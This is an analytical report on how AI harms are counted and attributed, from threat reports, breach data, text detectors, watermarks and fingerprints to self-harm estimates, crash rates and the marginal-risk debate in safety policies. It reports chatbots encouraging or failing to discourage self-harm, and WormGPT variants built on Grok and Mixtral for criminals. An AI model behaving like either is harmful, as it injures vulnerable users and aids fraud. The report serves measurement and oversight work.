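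Threat reports can't show the rate of misuse. Anthropic describes the cases in its September 2026 report as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical ones. A longer list next year could reflect better detection rather than more misuse.

### Anthropic's data and Verizon's breaches

The *2026 DBIR* (2026), telecoms company Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, compares a developer's records with records of harm. Anthropic supplied data from March 2025 to February 2026 on 793 threat actors. It had taken action against all of them for malicious cyber activity and had enough information to analyse each one's behaviour. It classified their requests using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. The median actor sought help with about 15 techniques. Fewer than 1% of the actors fell into Anthropic's two highest risk categories.

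Verizon then compared these requests with its own breach data. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a victim's systems. If AI made phishing much more effective, one might expect phishing to account for a growing share of breaches, but that share had barely moved in several years. Verizon suggests that AI may not be raising the success rate of phishing against the organisations it tracks. It adds that its study does not cover fraud against individuals, where success rates could have risen undetected.

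The figures for software flaws are closer, but the similarity means little. Exploiting these flaws accounted for 32% of the AI-assisted entry techniques and was the starting point for 31% of breaches, according to the web page for Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). The first figure describes what banned users asked Claude about, while the second describes how attackers got in, with or without AI. The breaches also took place between November 2024 and October 2025, so the two datasets overlap for only eight months.

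The datasets share a list of techniques but no incidents. Nothing in them shows that any of the 793 actors caused any of the breaches in Verizon's data. Someone who asked Claude for help with a phishing page in April may never have sent it to anyone. To connect an actor to a breach, investigators would need a detail that appears in both records, such as the internet address of the attacker's server. Anthropic's threat report lists such details for several cases, and a company that suspects an attack can look for them in its own logs.

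*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives Anthropic's fuller account of the data, which by then covered 832 accounts. Most of the activity was preparation. About 69% of the actors used AI to develop tools such as malware, but only 6.5% used it to move through a network they had already entered. Anthropic therefore saw much less of the stage at which attackers do damage.

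Anthropic gives each actor a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their factors, which would reduce the score to zero whenever no victim was known. Guru and colleagues add them instead, so an actor who built working malware still scores points even if Anthropic has no evidence that anyone used it. This method is sensible for deciding whom to investigate, but it means the average score can rise without any rise in harm.

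The share of actors with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also state that the number of actors using AI for cyber operations is growing. This sample can't establish that, because Anthropic chose the 832 from a larger pool of banned accounts based on how much it knew about them.

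### Traces in the text

When nobody has the logs, investigators have only the accountant's email to examine. AI-text detectors, which learn from examples of human and machine writing, have become much better at recognising machine-written text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on passages of known origin. Pangram, a commercial detector, performed best and almost never mistook human writing for machine writing or the reverse, while the open-source detector did far worse. But these detectors only estimate whether a machine wrote the text and don't identify which model it was.

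A classifier can tell models apart under laboratory conditions. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained one on answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It identified the model behind a new answer 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The models differ in the words and phrases they tend to use, and traces of these differences remained even after another model had rewritten the text. However, the classifier could only choose among the five, so it would also have attributed an email by a person or a sixth model to one of them. All five developers have since released newer models, and a classifier has to be trained on each.

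Even a good test can mislead when the model in question wrote few of the texts. Suppose investigators collect 100,000 phishing emails, of which model A wrote 2%. Their test flags 90% of model A's emails (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of all the others:

- true matches = 2,000 × 90% = 1,800
- false matches = 98,000 × 5% = 4,900

Only 27% of the 6,700 flagged emails came from model A. Attributing all of them to model A would overstate its share more than threefold, and a firm that blamed model A for its flagged email would probably be wrong.

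To follow a trend, though, investigators need only the total, and they can correct it if they know the test's error rates:

share from model A = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate) = (6.7% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 2%

When the share is small, this correction is sensitive to small errors in the false-positive rate. If the investigators assumed a rate of 4%, they would estimate model A's share at 3.1%, but if they assumed 6%, they would estimate it at 0.8%. An error of one percentage point is easy to make when a test's developers measured its accuracy on essays or product reviews and the investigators apply it to phishing emails.

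Population methods estimate the AI-written share of a body of text from word frequencies, without judging each document. Researchers measure how often words occur in human writing, usually from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and in text they know a model wrote. They then work out which mixture of the two best fits the new text. For example, if a word appears in 0.1% of human-written emails, 2% of AI-written emails and 0.48% of this year's emails, then AI wrote about a fifth of this year's emails, since (0.48 − 0.1) ÷ (2 − 0.1) = 0.2. Real studies combine many words, because any single word's frequency can change for other reasons.

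*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this approach and estimated that by late 2024 about 18% of the text in American consumers' financial complaints was written with AI's help. Because consumers wrote these complaints, the figure shows how people report harm, not what caused it. An analyst who applied the same method to fraud reports could easily mistake the victims' use of AI for the fraudsters'.

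Researchers could in principle give each model its own word profile and estimate several models' shares at once. But the profiles overlap, and they change with new releases and users' instructions. People also pick up words that models use unusually often, which would make the AI-written share appear to grow even if it had not.

A watermark, by contrast, is a trace that a developer adds deliberately. As the model writes, a secret key slightly influences its choice among suitable words, and anyone with the key can later test a text for the resulting pattern. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's system, SynthID-Text, which Google tested on nearly 20 million Gemini responses. A clear match can identify the developer, which a general AI detector can't do. But a three-line email contains little text to test,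 and rewriting weakens the pattern. The method also depends on each developer to apply a watermark and run the test, and people who run an open-weight model themselves can leave the watermark out. If the accountant's email has no watermark, almost any model could still have written it.

### Modified copies and imitations

It can also be unclear what counts as the same model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples). The new version keeps most of what the original learned but may write quite differently, so a classifier trained to recognise the original's style may fail to identify the new version's text.

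Developers can make a model easier to trace by training it to give a secret reply to a secret question. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, added such fingerprints to 11 models and found that they could survive further training. An investigator with access to a suspicious chatbot can ask it the question, and the reply may identify the underlying model. This doesn't help someone who has only an email that the chatbot may have written.

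Merging combines the parameters of two or more models, for example by averaging them, which makes it harder to trace a harm to its origin. If a merged model writes a fraudulent email, no examination can attribute the email to just one of the original models, because they all contributed to the parameters that produced every word.

The name of a criminal tool may not identify the model behind it. A seller marketed a chatbot called WormGPT to criminals in 2023, and others have since reused the name. Cato Networks, a security company, examined two later versions in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (2025). It concluded from their hidden instructions and answers that one ran on Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The Grok version used xAI's programming interface, so xAI should have had a record of the requests, but Mistral may have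 had none. A police report that named only "WormGPT" would not show which model was involved.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, copies no parameters. Anthropic reports that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba made over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026, and that Alibaba used transcripts of Claude's reasoning to help train its Qwen models. Comparing Qwen's parameters with Claude's would not reveal this, since Alibaba would have had only Claude's outputs. Qwen's writing might reveal it, because a model trained on Claude's outputs can pick up its phrasing, but a style classifier could then mistake Qwen's text for Claude's.

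A model can also learn from several others. Anthropic found that researchers at Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, had collected answers from another American lab's leading model and used Claude mainly to grade them. Suppose the fraudster's email came from a home-made variant of a model trained this way. The American labs might have logs of the exchanges used to train the original model, and Zhipu would know how it had used them, but the only record of the fraudster's request would be on the fraudster's own computer.

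## Separating more use, more danger and more reporting

Even if investigators could trace every recorded harm to a model, a rising count would not show that the model had become more dangerous. People might be using it more, or victims might be reporting more of what happens to them. The following identity separates these possibilities:

recorded harm = exposure × harm per exposure × reporting rate

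Exposure is the amount of use, or the number of occasions, in which the harm could occur. The reporting rate is the share of harms that are counted in the statistic.

Suppose a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous advice about medicines, and a country's poison centre records 200 resulting cases in one year and 1,200 in the next. Meanwhile, conversations about medicines increase from 10 million to 30 million, and a publicity campaign raises the share of cases that reach the centre from 4% to 10%. Then:

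- first year: 200 ÷ 4% = 5,000 poisonings, or 500 per million conversations
- second year: 1,200 ÷ 10% = 12,000 poisonings, or 400 per million conversations

Recorded poisonings rose sixfold, while use tripled and the reporting rate rose 2.5-fold. Harm per conversation therefore fell by 20% (6 ÷ (3 × 2.5) = 0.8), even though the number of people poisoned more than doubled. These figures would be consistent with a safety case based on falling risk per conversation, but might contradict one based on no increase in poisonings.

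The answer depends heavily on the reporting rate, which is usually the hardest of the three factors to measure. If reporting had only doubled, harm per conversation would have stayed the same, and if it had risen 1.5-fold, harm per conversation would have risen by a third.

An analyst can estimate a trend without knowing the reporting rate if that rate is constant, because it cancels out when one year's reported count is divided by another's. Trends are therefore often more reliable than totals. But the reporting rate for AI harms is unlikely to stay constant while news coverage makes victims more suspicious and agencies add new boxes to their forms.

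### Monitoring questions and verdicts

Mengesha and colleagues turn this reasoning into a procedure for comparing two periods. The analyst begins with a monitoring question that specifies who or what is at risk (the subject), what exposes them to the harm (the opportunity), the harmful event to count (the risk event), and the period (the timeframe). For example, among Americans who receive a call from a cloned voice, how many lose money per year? Changing "receive a call" to "own a telephone" would give a much larger exposure and a different rate, so the analyst has to define the opportunity before counting.

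The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in each period, using the best available of four tiers of evidence. Tier 1 is a direct measurement from an authoritative source. Tier 2 combines partial sources, such as a survey and a census. Tier 3 is a plausible range given by experts. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst abstains (tier 4). The result deserves only as much confidence as the weaker of the two estimates.

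The two trends together give one of four trajectories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

If the analyst can't establish both trends, the harm is labelled "Unclassifiable". Mengesha and colleagues treat this as a finding because it identifies a harm for which nobody is collecting adequate data. They also warn that the labels don't indicate scale. The poisonings in the example would count as "Mitigating" even though 7,000 more people were poisoned.

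The analyst gives each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of two means that the true value has a 95% chance of lying between half and twice the estimate. A computer then draws thousands of random values within these margins and classifies each draw. The analyst chooses the factors by judgement, so the resulting percentages are no more reliable than that judgement.

### Chatbots and self-harm, 2024 to 2025

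The main test of the framework is to estimate how many conversations per year involve an American user seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot that encourages such thoughts or acts, or fails to discourage them. Mengesha and colleagues found no direct count, so they estimated the number from OpenAI's published figures and estimates of how many people use chatbots.

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users by that December, so at a rate of 0.15%, nearly 1.3 million people worldwide would have such conversations each week.

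About 18% of ChatGPT's users are American. Mengesha and colleagues used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to add users of other chatbots, and estimated that weekly American users of all chatbots grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They then applied the 0.15% to every month to calculate exposure.

For harm, they used OpenAI's tests of how its models respond to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. They put the share of undesired responses at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after the release of GPT-5, and 8% from October, after an update. For December 2025 the calculation runs roughly as follows:

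- 243 million users × 0.15% = about 365,000 conversations a week, or 1.6 million in the month
- 1.6 million × 8% = about 126,000 conversations with an undesired response

Adding up the months gives the yearly totals.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with an undesired response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
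| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The verdict is Mitigating, because exposure grew faster than harm. (Mengesha and colleagues print the last division upside down, as 3/1.7, but their answer of 0.55 is about right for 1.7/3.)

They give Mitigating a probability of 58.6%, Unclassifiable 31.6% and Escalating 9.8%, using uncertainty factors of two for harm and 1.5 for exposure. These probabilities differ from the shares of the random draws, about 82% of which come out as Mitigating and 14% as Escalating on those inputs. The method takes the gap between these two shares, 68%, and divides it between Mitigating and Escalating in proportion to their shares of the draws. It assigns the remaining probability to Unclassifiable.

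The yearly totals show harm rising 1.7-fold, but they don't show how it changed within 2025. By the same method and assumptions, the monthly number of undesired conversations rose from about 130,000 in January 2024 to roughly 600,000 in July 2025, then fell back to about 130,000 that December. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier can't detect a spike and reversal within a period.

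### One developer's rates for every chatbot

The estimate's greatest weakness for attribution is that it applies OpenAI's rates to every chatbot. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this and note that Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini. Because the estimate uses the same rates for every developer, it can't distinguish one whose safeguards improved from one whose safeguards didn't.

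Suppose that in late 2025 ChatGPT had 60% of the relevant conversations and one rival had the other 40%. Suppose also that ChatGPT gave undesired responses in 8% of its conversations, as in OpenAI's tests, while the rival still gave them in 60%. Out of every 1,000 conversations, ChatGPT would have 48 with undesired responses and the rival would have 240. The rival would account for 83% of the harm, but an analyst who assumed a rate of 8% for both would assign it 40%. The analyst would also estimate a total of 80 conversations with undesired responses instead of 288.

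The estimate also depends more on OpenAI's tests than it appears to. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of undesired responses, so dividing harm by exposure largely cancels out any error in the user numbers. The same is true of the 0.15%, if it is wrong by the same proportion throughout. The simulation nonetheless draws harm and exposure independently. The result of the division is essentially the share of undesired responses, averaged over each year. The finding that chatbots became safer per conversation therefore restates the finding that OpenAI's newer models did better in OpenAI's tests. Those test results are a leading indicator, and multiplying them by user numbers doesn't produce an outcome statistic.

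The tests may not represent ordinary use either. OpenAI chose challenging conversations, in which a model presumably fails more often than usual, so 2.4 million and 4 million could be far too high. The published results also don't go back beyond GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, so the 60% for the preceding months is an extrapolation. The 0.15% is a single figure from late 2025, so if people confided in chatbots less readily in early 2024, both exposure and harm grew by more than estimated.

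Most importantly, no step in the calculation connects the 4 million conversations to deaths or hospital admissions. Some users who received an undesired response will have come to no harm, and some of those who did harm themselves would have done so without a chatbot.

Incident databases come closer to measuring injuries, but they contain very few cases. After removing duplicates and general articles from the OECD's monitor, Mengesha and colleagues were left with one American case in 2024 and three in 2025. Their automated count of people harmed in the AI Incident Database rose from two in 2024 to at least 10,014 in 2025. Almost all of that increase came from two entries, one about OpenAI's own statement on users with suicidal thoughts and the other about chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. Such a count can therefore show a sudden surge in harm for a developer that publishes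 how many of its users are in distress, but not for one that publishes nothing.

### Self-driving cars, where somebody counts the miles

For self-driving cars, the framework's verdict is again Mitigating, but firmer, with a probability of 91%. American companies must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Mengesha and colleagues cite 537 such incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of which involved property damage and not injury. They estimate that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so incidents per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4.

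The crash count is a direct measurement, though the agency warns that it may receive several reports about the same crash. The mileage is an estimate. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues took the total announced by Waymo, the largest operator, and scaled it up to cover the whole industry. They had two figures for Waymo's share, 49% of the industry's miles and 68% of its crash reports, and averaged the two. Using the crash share assumes that Waymo crashes as often per mile as its competitors, which is something a regulator would want to find out.

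The conclusion doesn't depend on that assumption. The 2025 rate would be about 4.4 incidents per million miles if Waymo's share was 49%, and about 7.5 if it was 68%, both below 9.4. A regulator could also calculate a rate for each company from that company's crash reports and mileage. For chatbots, the corresponding figures would be each developer's number of relevant conversations and a record of the injuries that followed them.

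Self-driving cars also make it possible to check how well news-based counts work. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report collisions within ten days and their mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compares these mandatory collision reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 onwards. The database recorded at most four incidents in a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was only 0.123, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall in perfect step. Allowing for late news coverage raised it to no more than 0.199.

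The paper then sorts each month into one of six phases, such as "Rapid Expansion", according to the level and direction of the count. The two sources put a month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, whereas chance alone would produce 9.7%. On a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, Cohen's kappa, this gives:

(15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7) = 0.062

A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, although California received at least one collision report every month. The database also covers a few incidents in other states and crashes of Teslas that a human was supervising, which may explain part of the mismatch. Even so, an analyst with only the news-based count would have learned almost nothing about when collisions rose or fell.

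Dividing the news-based count by California's mileage suggests that incidents per mile fell while the raw count stayed flat. The paper attributes the number of incidents to growing deployment rather than growing danger. That is plausible, but the downward slope is weak evidence for it. If there were no real trend, a downward slope at least as steep would still appear by chance about 27% of the time.

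### Attacks that nobody counts

Mengesha and colleagues reached no conclusion about AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial firms. In Verizon's data, breaches at these firms fell from 117 to 50 from one year to the next, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most of the sector's breaches involved firms of unknown size, so the fall at large firms may only reflect which organisations gave Verizon their data. The figures also did not separate out attacks that used AI. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that practically all sophisticated attacks now use it. If so, labelling breaches as AI-enabled no longer helps to distinguish between them.

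Exposure was even harder to estimate, because it should include every failed attack. Almost all the incidents Verizon recorded at large financial firms were successful breaches, probably because firms deal with failed attacks internally. Counting the firms would be easier, as there are perhaps 1,500 to 2,500 worldwide. But that number barely changes from year to year, while the number of attacks on each firm could rise tenfold.

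Deepfake investment scams could not be classified, for similar reasons. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose 1.5-fold between 2024 and 2025. If exposure means the number of Americans online, which hardly changed, harm per exposure also rose about 1.5-fold, which looks like a worsening. But harm per exposure fell to less than 0.4 of its former level, which looks like a success, if exposure means the number of scam attempts and these quadrupled. Security companies publish figures for the growth in deepfakes, including a fourfold rise in one year and a 1,300% rise in attempts against call centres, but these figures measure different things and none is a count of investment scams aimed at Americans.

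Unlike operators of self-driving cars, fraudsters and hackers don't report figures on their activity, and their intended victims have little reason to report failed attempts.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* does reach a conclusion on deepfakes, but with a much weaker measure of exposure. It counts the "stars", or bookmarks, that users of the code-sharing site GitHub gave to eight deepfake tools, and gives older stars less weight. After adjusting for this and for Google searches, it finds that deepfake incidents moved to a persistently higher level in March 2022. The result holds under several changes to the settings. But a star shows only that a programmer took an interest in a tool, not that anyone used it to make a deepfake, and one fraudster may make thousands of deepfakes. The paper therefore describes its result as a pattern in reporting relative to the availability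 of tools, not as a measure of risk per use.

### The surge in recorded software flaws

The number of recorded software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker might exploit, more than doubled in 2026. VulnCheck, a security company, had counted 100,222 by 13 November (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Another tracker had 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

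A recorded flaw is not a harm, and finding one often prevents harm because the software's maker can then fix it. In terms of the identity, AI has mainly raised the reporting rate: many of these flaws had been sitting undiscovered in old code. Record-keeping changed too. According to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, two organisations that catalogue flaws expanded their work and added old records retrospectively. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) likewise attributes the rise to changes in reporting as well as to AI. (Both articles discuss a mid-year forecast of about 66,000 flaws for 2026, which the actual count had far exceeded by November.)

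The share of flaws that attackers exploit is more informative. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) compares the first half of 2026 with the previous six months. Recorded flaws rose by 45%, but newly exploited ones rose by only 10%, to 495, or 1.4% of those recorded. The share had been 1.9% a year earlier, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), and was still near 1.4% in November.

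A steady or falling share can still mean more attacks. If attackers exploited 1.9% of the flaws recorded in 2025, that would be about 900, whereas 1.4% of 100,222 is about 1,400. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google's researchers, who use a separate and much smaller count, also found an increase, from an average of 10.5 exploited flaws a month in 2025 to 18 a month between January and August 2026.

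The share also falls temporarily whenever discovery speeds up, because exploitation takes time. For example, if researchers record 2,000 flaws a month and attackers exploit 2% of them, always six months later, attackers exploit 40 flaws a month. If researchers then start recording 4,000 a month, attackers will still exploit only 40 a month for the next six months, and the share will drop to 1% even though the new flaws are as dangerous as the old ones. Garrity warns of this delay. In the first half of 2026, the median time from publication to the first known exploitation was 80 days.

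Comparing flaws of the same age avoids much of the problem. About 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 were attacked within 31 days of publication, about as many as in 2024 (196) and 2025 (194), even though researchers were publishing far more flaws. This suggests that most of the extra flaws were not attacked quickly. It doesn't rule out later attacks or ones that nobody has noticed.

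None of these counts shows which model, if any, the attackers used. Garrity identified 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help and confirmed that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. The AI label refers only to how the flaws were found. By 9 November VulnCheck could credit only 442 of the year's flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the total, so Anthropic alone doesn't explain the rise in discoveries either.

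Greig (2026), in *Google*, describes a flaw in BeyondTrust software that an AI research agent, Hacktron AI, found on its own. Within four days of the flaw's publication, Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it, and five more groups followed within a week. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to turn published flaws into working attacks more quickly. But the only AI system named in this case is Hacktron AI, and an analyst who attributed the break-ins to it would be blaming a research tool for the attackers' actions.

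## What would have happened without the model

A model's causal effect on a harm is the difference between the harm that occurred with the model in use and the harm that would have occurred if the model had been absent or different. Agencies can count the first amount, but analysts have to estimate the second, called the counterfactual baseline, because nobody can rerun the same year without the model.

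In a small, controlled task, a developer can observe outcomes both with and without an AI system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a safety case for using AI to help evaluate tenders, or bids for a contract. It compares a person working with an AI system against two people working together, on 200 synthetic cases. The rate of inconsistent decisions was 0.2% lower with the AI. A gap that small is much stronger evidence that using the AI is no worse than that it is better. An analyst who studies a country's fraud losses, however, can't observe the same country without the model, so they must choose among several hypothetical worlds for the comparison.

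### Three baselines

The broadest baseline is a world with no generative AI, which is used to estimate how much harm the technology causes as a whole. This suits a regulator, who can impose a rule on every developer at once so that users can't avoid it by switching to another company's model. Researchers who model AI risk often start with this baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the risk without language models from past frequencies, case studies, incident reports and experts' judgement. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for scenarios such as phishing and ransomware, then estimates the risk if every attacker in the scenario makes full use of AI. The difference between the two estimates is an effect of AI in general and can't be attributed to one model. The past frequencies are also getting old,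 since figures from after late 2022 may already include attackers who used AI.

A narrower baseline removes only the model in question and leaves its rivals available. Comparing actual harm with this baseline gives the effect of releasing the model. This comparison fits a safety case because a developer controls only its own releases.

A court usually needs a baseline in which the developer released the same model with better safeguards. Someone who sues for negligence typically has to show that the developer failed to take a reasonable precaution and that the precaution would have prevented the injury. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice and not merely by common practice, so a developer can't defend itself just by showing that its rivals were equally careless. The claimant still has to specify the precaution, because a filter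 that stops half of all fraudulent requests and one that stops nearly all of them lead to different estimates of the harm.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes several other baselines that developers have written into their safety policies. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons concerns how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's compares expected harm with a baseline without generative AI. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a footnote to the threshold for novel weapons gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. These dates matter because a model no better than GPT-4, which came out in 2023, might help a novice a good deal compared with the tools of 2021 but not at all compared with those of 2023.

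### The attributable fraction

When researchers can compare people who were exposed to something with similar people who weren't, they often report the relative risk (RR), which is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it. The attributable fraction is the share of harm among the exposed that would not have occurred without the exposure:

attributable fraction = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

- RR = 1.2: 0.2 ÷ 1.2 = 17%
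- RR = 2: 1 ÷ 2 = 50%

For example, suppose that 120 in every 100,000 users of a chatbot poison themselves with medicines in a year, compared with 100 in every 100,000 similar people who don't use it. The relative risk is 1.2, and 20 of the 120 poisonings, or 17%, would not have happened without the chatbot.

The fraction applies only to users, whereas an outcome statistic covers everyone. If one person in ten uses the chatbot and it doubles their risk of poisoning, it causes half of the poisonings among users but raises the national total by only 10%. Ordinary year-to-year variation could hide a rise of that size.

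The formula also assumes that users and non-users would have had the same risk if the chatbot hadn't existed. This assumption fails when people at risk seek out the tool, a problem known as confounding. Suppose that in a population of a million, 100,000 people are in severe distress. Each year 2% of them are admitted to hospital for self-harm, compared with 0.1% of everyone else. A chatbot that has no effect on anyone's behaviour attracts 40% of those in distress and 10% of the others. Then:

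- users: 800 + 90 = 890 admissions among 130,000 people, or 0.68%
- non-users: 1,200 + 810 = 2,010 admissions among 870,000 people, or 0.23%

The relative risk is almost 3, and the formula attributes two-thirds of the users' admissions to a chatbot that caused none of them.

Comparing only people in distress would solve the problem here, because 2% of them are admitted whether they use the chatbot or not. But the analyst would need to know who was already in distress before first using it. The chatbot might have caused some of the distress recorded later, and adjusting for that distress would then hide a real effect. Similarly, if the most industrious fraudsters are the first to adopt a new model, they will commit more fraud than the others, as they did before adopting it.

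### Two models and 20,000 fraudsters

Even a perfect comparison between users and non-users wouldn't show what would happen if one model disappeared, because its users could turn to another. This is substitution. Suppose a country has 20,000 would-be fraudsters, half of whom use model A and half model B, and each of them commits one fraud a year. Without any AI, half would carry on by hand and half would give up. If only A is missing, 80% of its users switch to B, and half of the rest carry on by hand:

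- switch to B: 10,000 × 80% = 8,000
- carry on by hand: 2,000 × 50% = 1,000
- give up: 2,000 × 50% = 1,000

There would therefore be 1,000 fewer frauds without A, and 10,000 fewer without either model. Better safeguards on A would prevent even fewer than its absence. If they turned away half of A's fraudsters, and those 5,000 people behaved in the same way, 4,000 would switch to B, 500 would carry on by hand and 500 would give up.

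| State of the world | Frauds | Frauds prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Both models available, as now | 20,000 | none |
| A has better safeguards | 19,500 | 500 |
| A never released, B available | 19,000 | 1,000 |
| No generative AI | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The attributable fraction for A's users is 10% if B would still have been available without A, and 50% if there would have been no AI. The separate effects of A and B add up to only 2,000 frauds, but the two models together cause 10,000.

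The result depends heavily on how many people switch. A's absence would prevent 250 frauds if 95% of its users moved to B, and 2,500 if only half did. The developer of A can't determine this share from its own records. It may see that a fraudster's account is no longer active, but not whether the fraudster has given up or opened an account elsewhere. An outage or a ban can provide some evidence, since it removes one model while the others stay available.

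### The dispute over marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to a baseline, while absolute risk is the total. Everybody in the debate accepts that comparing a model with a baseline is useful. They disagree about whether a developer may use its competitors' models as the baseline and relax its own safeguards when a competitor's are weaker.

The argument in favour is that only added harm counts. If fraudsters can get the same help elsewhere, a strict developer pays for safeguards that protect almost nobody. Anthropic argues more broadly in its current policy that the combined risk from all developers is what matters to society, and that if careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

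The reply is that every developer can then excuse itself by pointing to the others. In the example, suppose both models start with safeguards that block every fraudster, leaving 10,000 frauds a year, all committed by hand. The developer of A then drops its safeguards. A's own 10,000 fraudsters use it to commit fraud, 8,000 of B's switch to A, and another 1,000 of B's carry on by hand, which makes 19,000 frauds. The developer of B drops its safeguards too, because doing so would add only 1,000 frauds. Either developer can then truthfully say that restoring its safeguards alone would prevent just 1,000 of the 20,000 frauds, even though restoring both sets would prevent 10,000.

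*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred to this kind of comparison. Meta's "critical" threshold applies only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". On a literal reading, two equally capable models could both fall below the threshold, since removing either would leave the other available. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to currently available tools, including open-weight models, and Amazon considers whether a model gives material help beyond existing tools and public research. Google DeepMind may adjust its security levels if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.

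OpenAI attaches more conditions. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, then acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the other developer's. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach. The framework uses a fixed baseline, the tools of 2021, to determine whether a model is dangerous, but OpenAI's response can also depend on what its competitors have released, which changes over time.

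Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to lower safeguards if a competitor crossed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, on the grounds that the extra risk attributable to Anthropic "would be small". The version in force since July 2026 separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic commits to staying in line with those recommendations only where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* considers it better to be honest about such constraints than to leave in place promises the company won't honour, but raises the concern that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

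All these clauses depend on counterfactuals that outsiders can't easily check and developers may not be able to check either. Williams and colleagues point out that a company would have to assess a competitor's capabilities, establish that its safeguards are weaker, and show that relaxing its own would not meaningfully raise the total risk. For misuse, that last step requires that criminals know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily, and gain no extra advantage from using two weakly protected models together. Williams and colleagues think the third condition is unlikely to hold, since one model may be good at something the other does badly.

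The substitution argument is much weaker for accidents. A fraudster refused by one chatbot has a reason to try another, but somebody who asks about a painkiller dose doesn't want dangerous advice and won't look for it if the first answer is safe. Better safeguards on model A would therefore prevent nearly all the harm from A's bad advice, however dangerous model B is. Williams and colleagues give harmful health advice and assistance with suicide as examples of risks that grow with the number of people exposed.

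Small additions can also accumulate. If each new model is allowed to raise a risk by 4% over the models already on the market, ten such releases in a row raise it by 48%, though no single developer has added more than 4%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve companies' policies, likewise warns that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards collectively. Fixing the baseline at a past date prevents this accumulation, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes static historical baselines and marginal risk as the two approaches open to developers. But each year a fixed baseline becomes a less realistic account of what would happen if one developer held back its next model.

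Older industries offer precedents for both positions. Williams and colleagues doubt that a regulator would let an aviation company relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport regulation does use a relative standard, but it requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, so matching the worst performer is not enough.

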